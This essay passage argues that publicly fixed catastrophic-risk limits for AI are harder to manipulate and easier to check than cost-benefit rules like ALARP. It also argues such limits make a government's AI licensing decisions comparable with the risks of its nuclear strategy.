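All of these rules let people change the answer when they see a benefit they want within reach. Charles Jones's planner accepts a much higher risk of extinction if AI also lengthens lives, so a company that wants to go ahead could raise its forecast of medical benefits. An operator under ALARP could raise its estimate of what a safeguard costs. If a government had fixed a limit years earlier, new claims about benefits would make no difference unless the government openly changed the limit. The company could still understate the risk, but outsiders would have to check only that estimate instead of a whole forecast of the future.

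People can also commit to other rules. Shulman and Thornley want advocates for future generations to promise to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, even where their own ethics would demand more. But such a promise would be hard to check, because an honest analyst could reach many different answers. A numerical limit makes a breach easier to see, though it binds nobody unless a breach has consequences, such as the loss of a licence or a mandatory vote in the legislature.

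Stated limits also make governments' choices comparable. Suppose a government refuses to license an AI system with a 0.5% chance of causing a collapse over ten years, while its nuclear strategy carries the same chance over the same period. Outsiders can't see the conflict if both decisions rest on private judgements of expected value, but if both limits are public, the government has to explain why it accepts a risk from its own military that it forbids a company to take.
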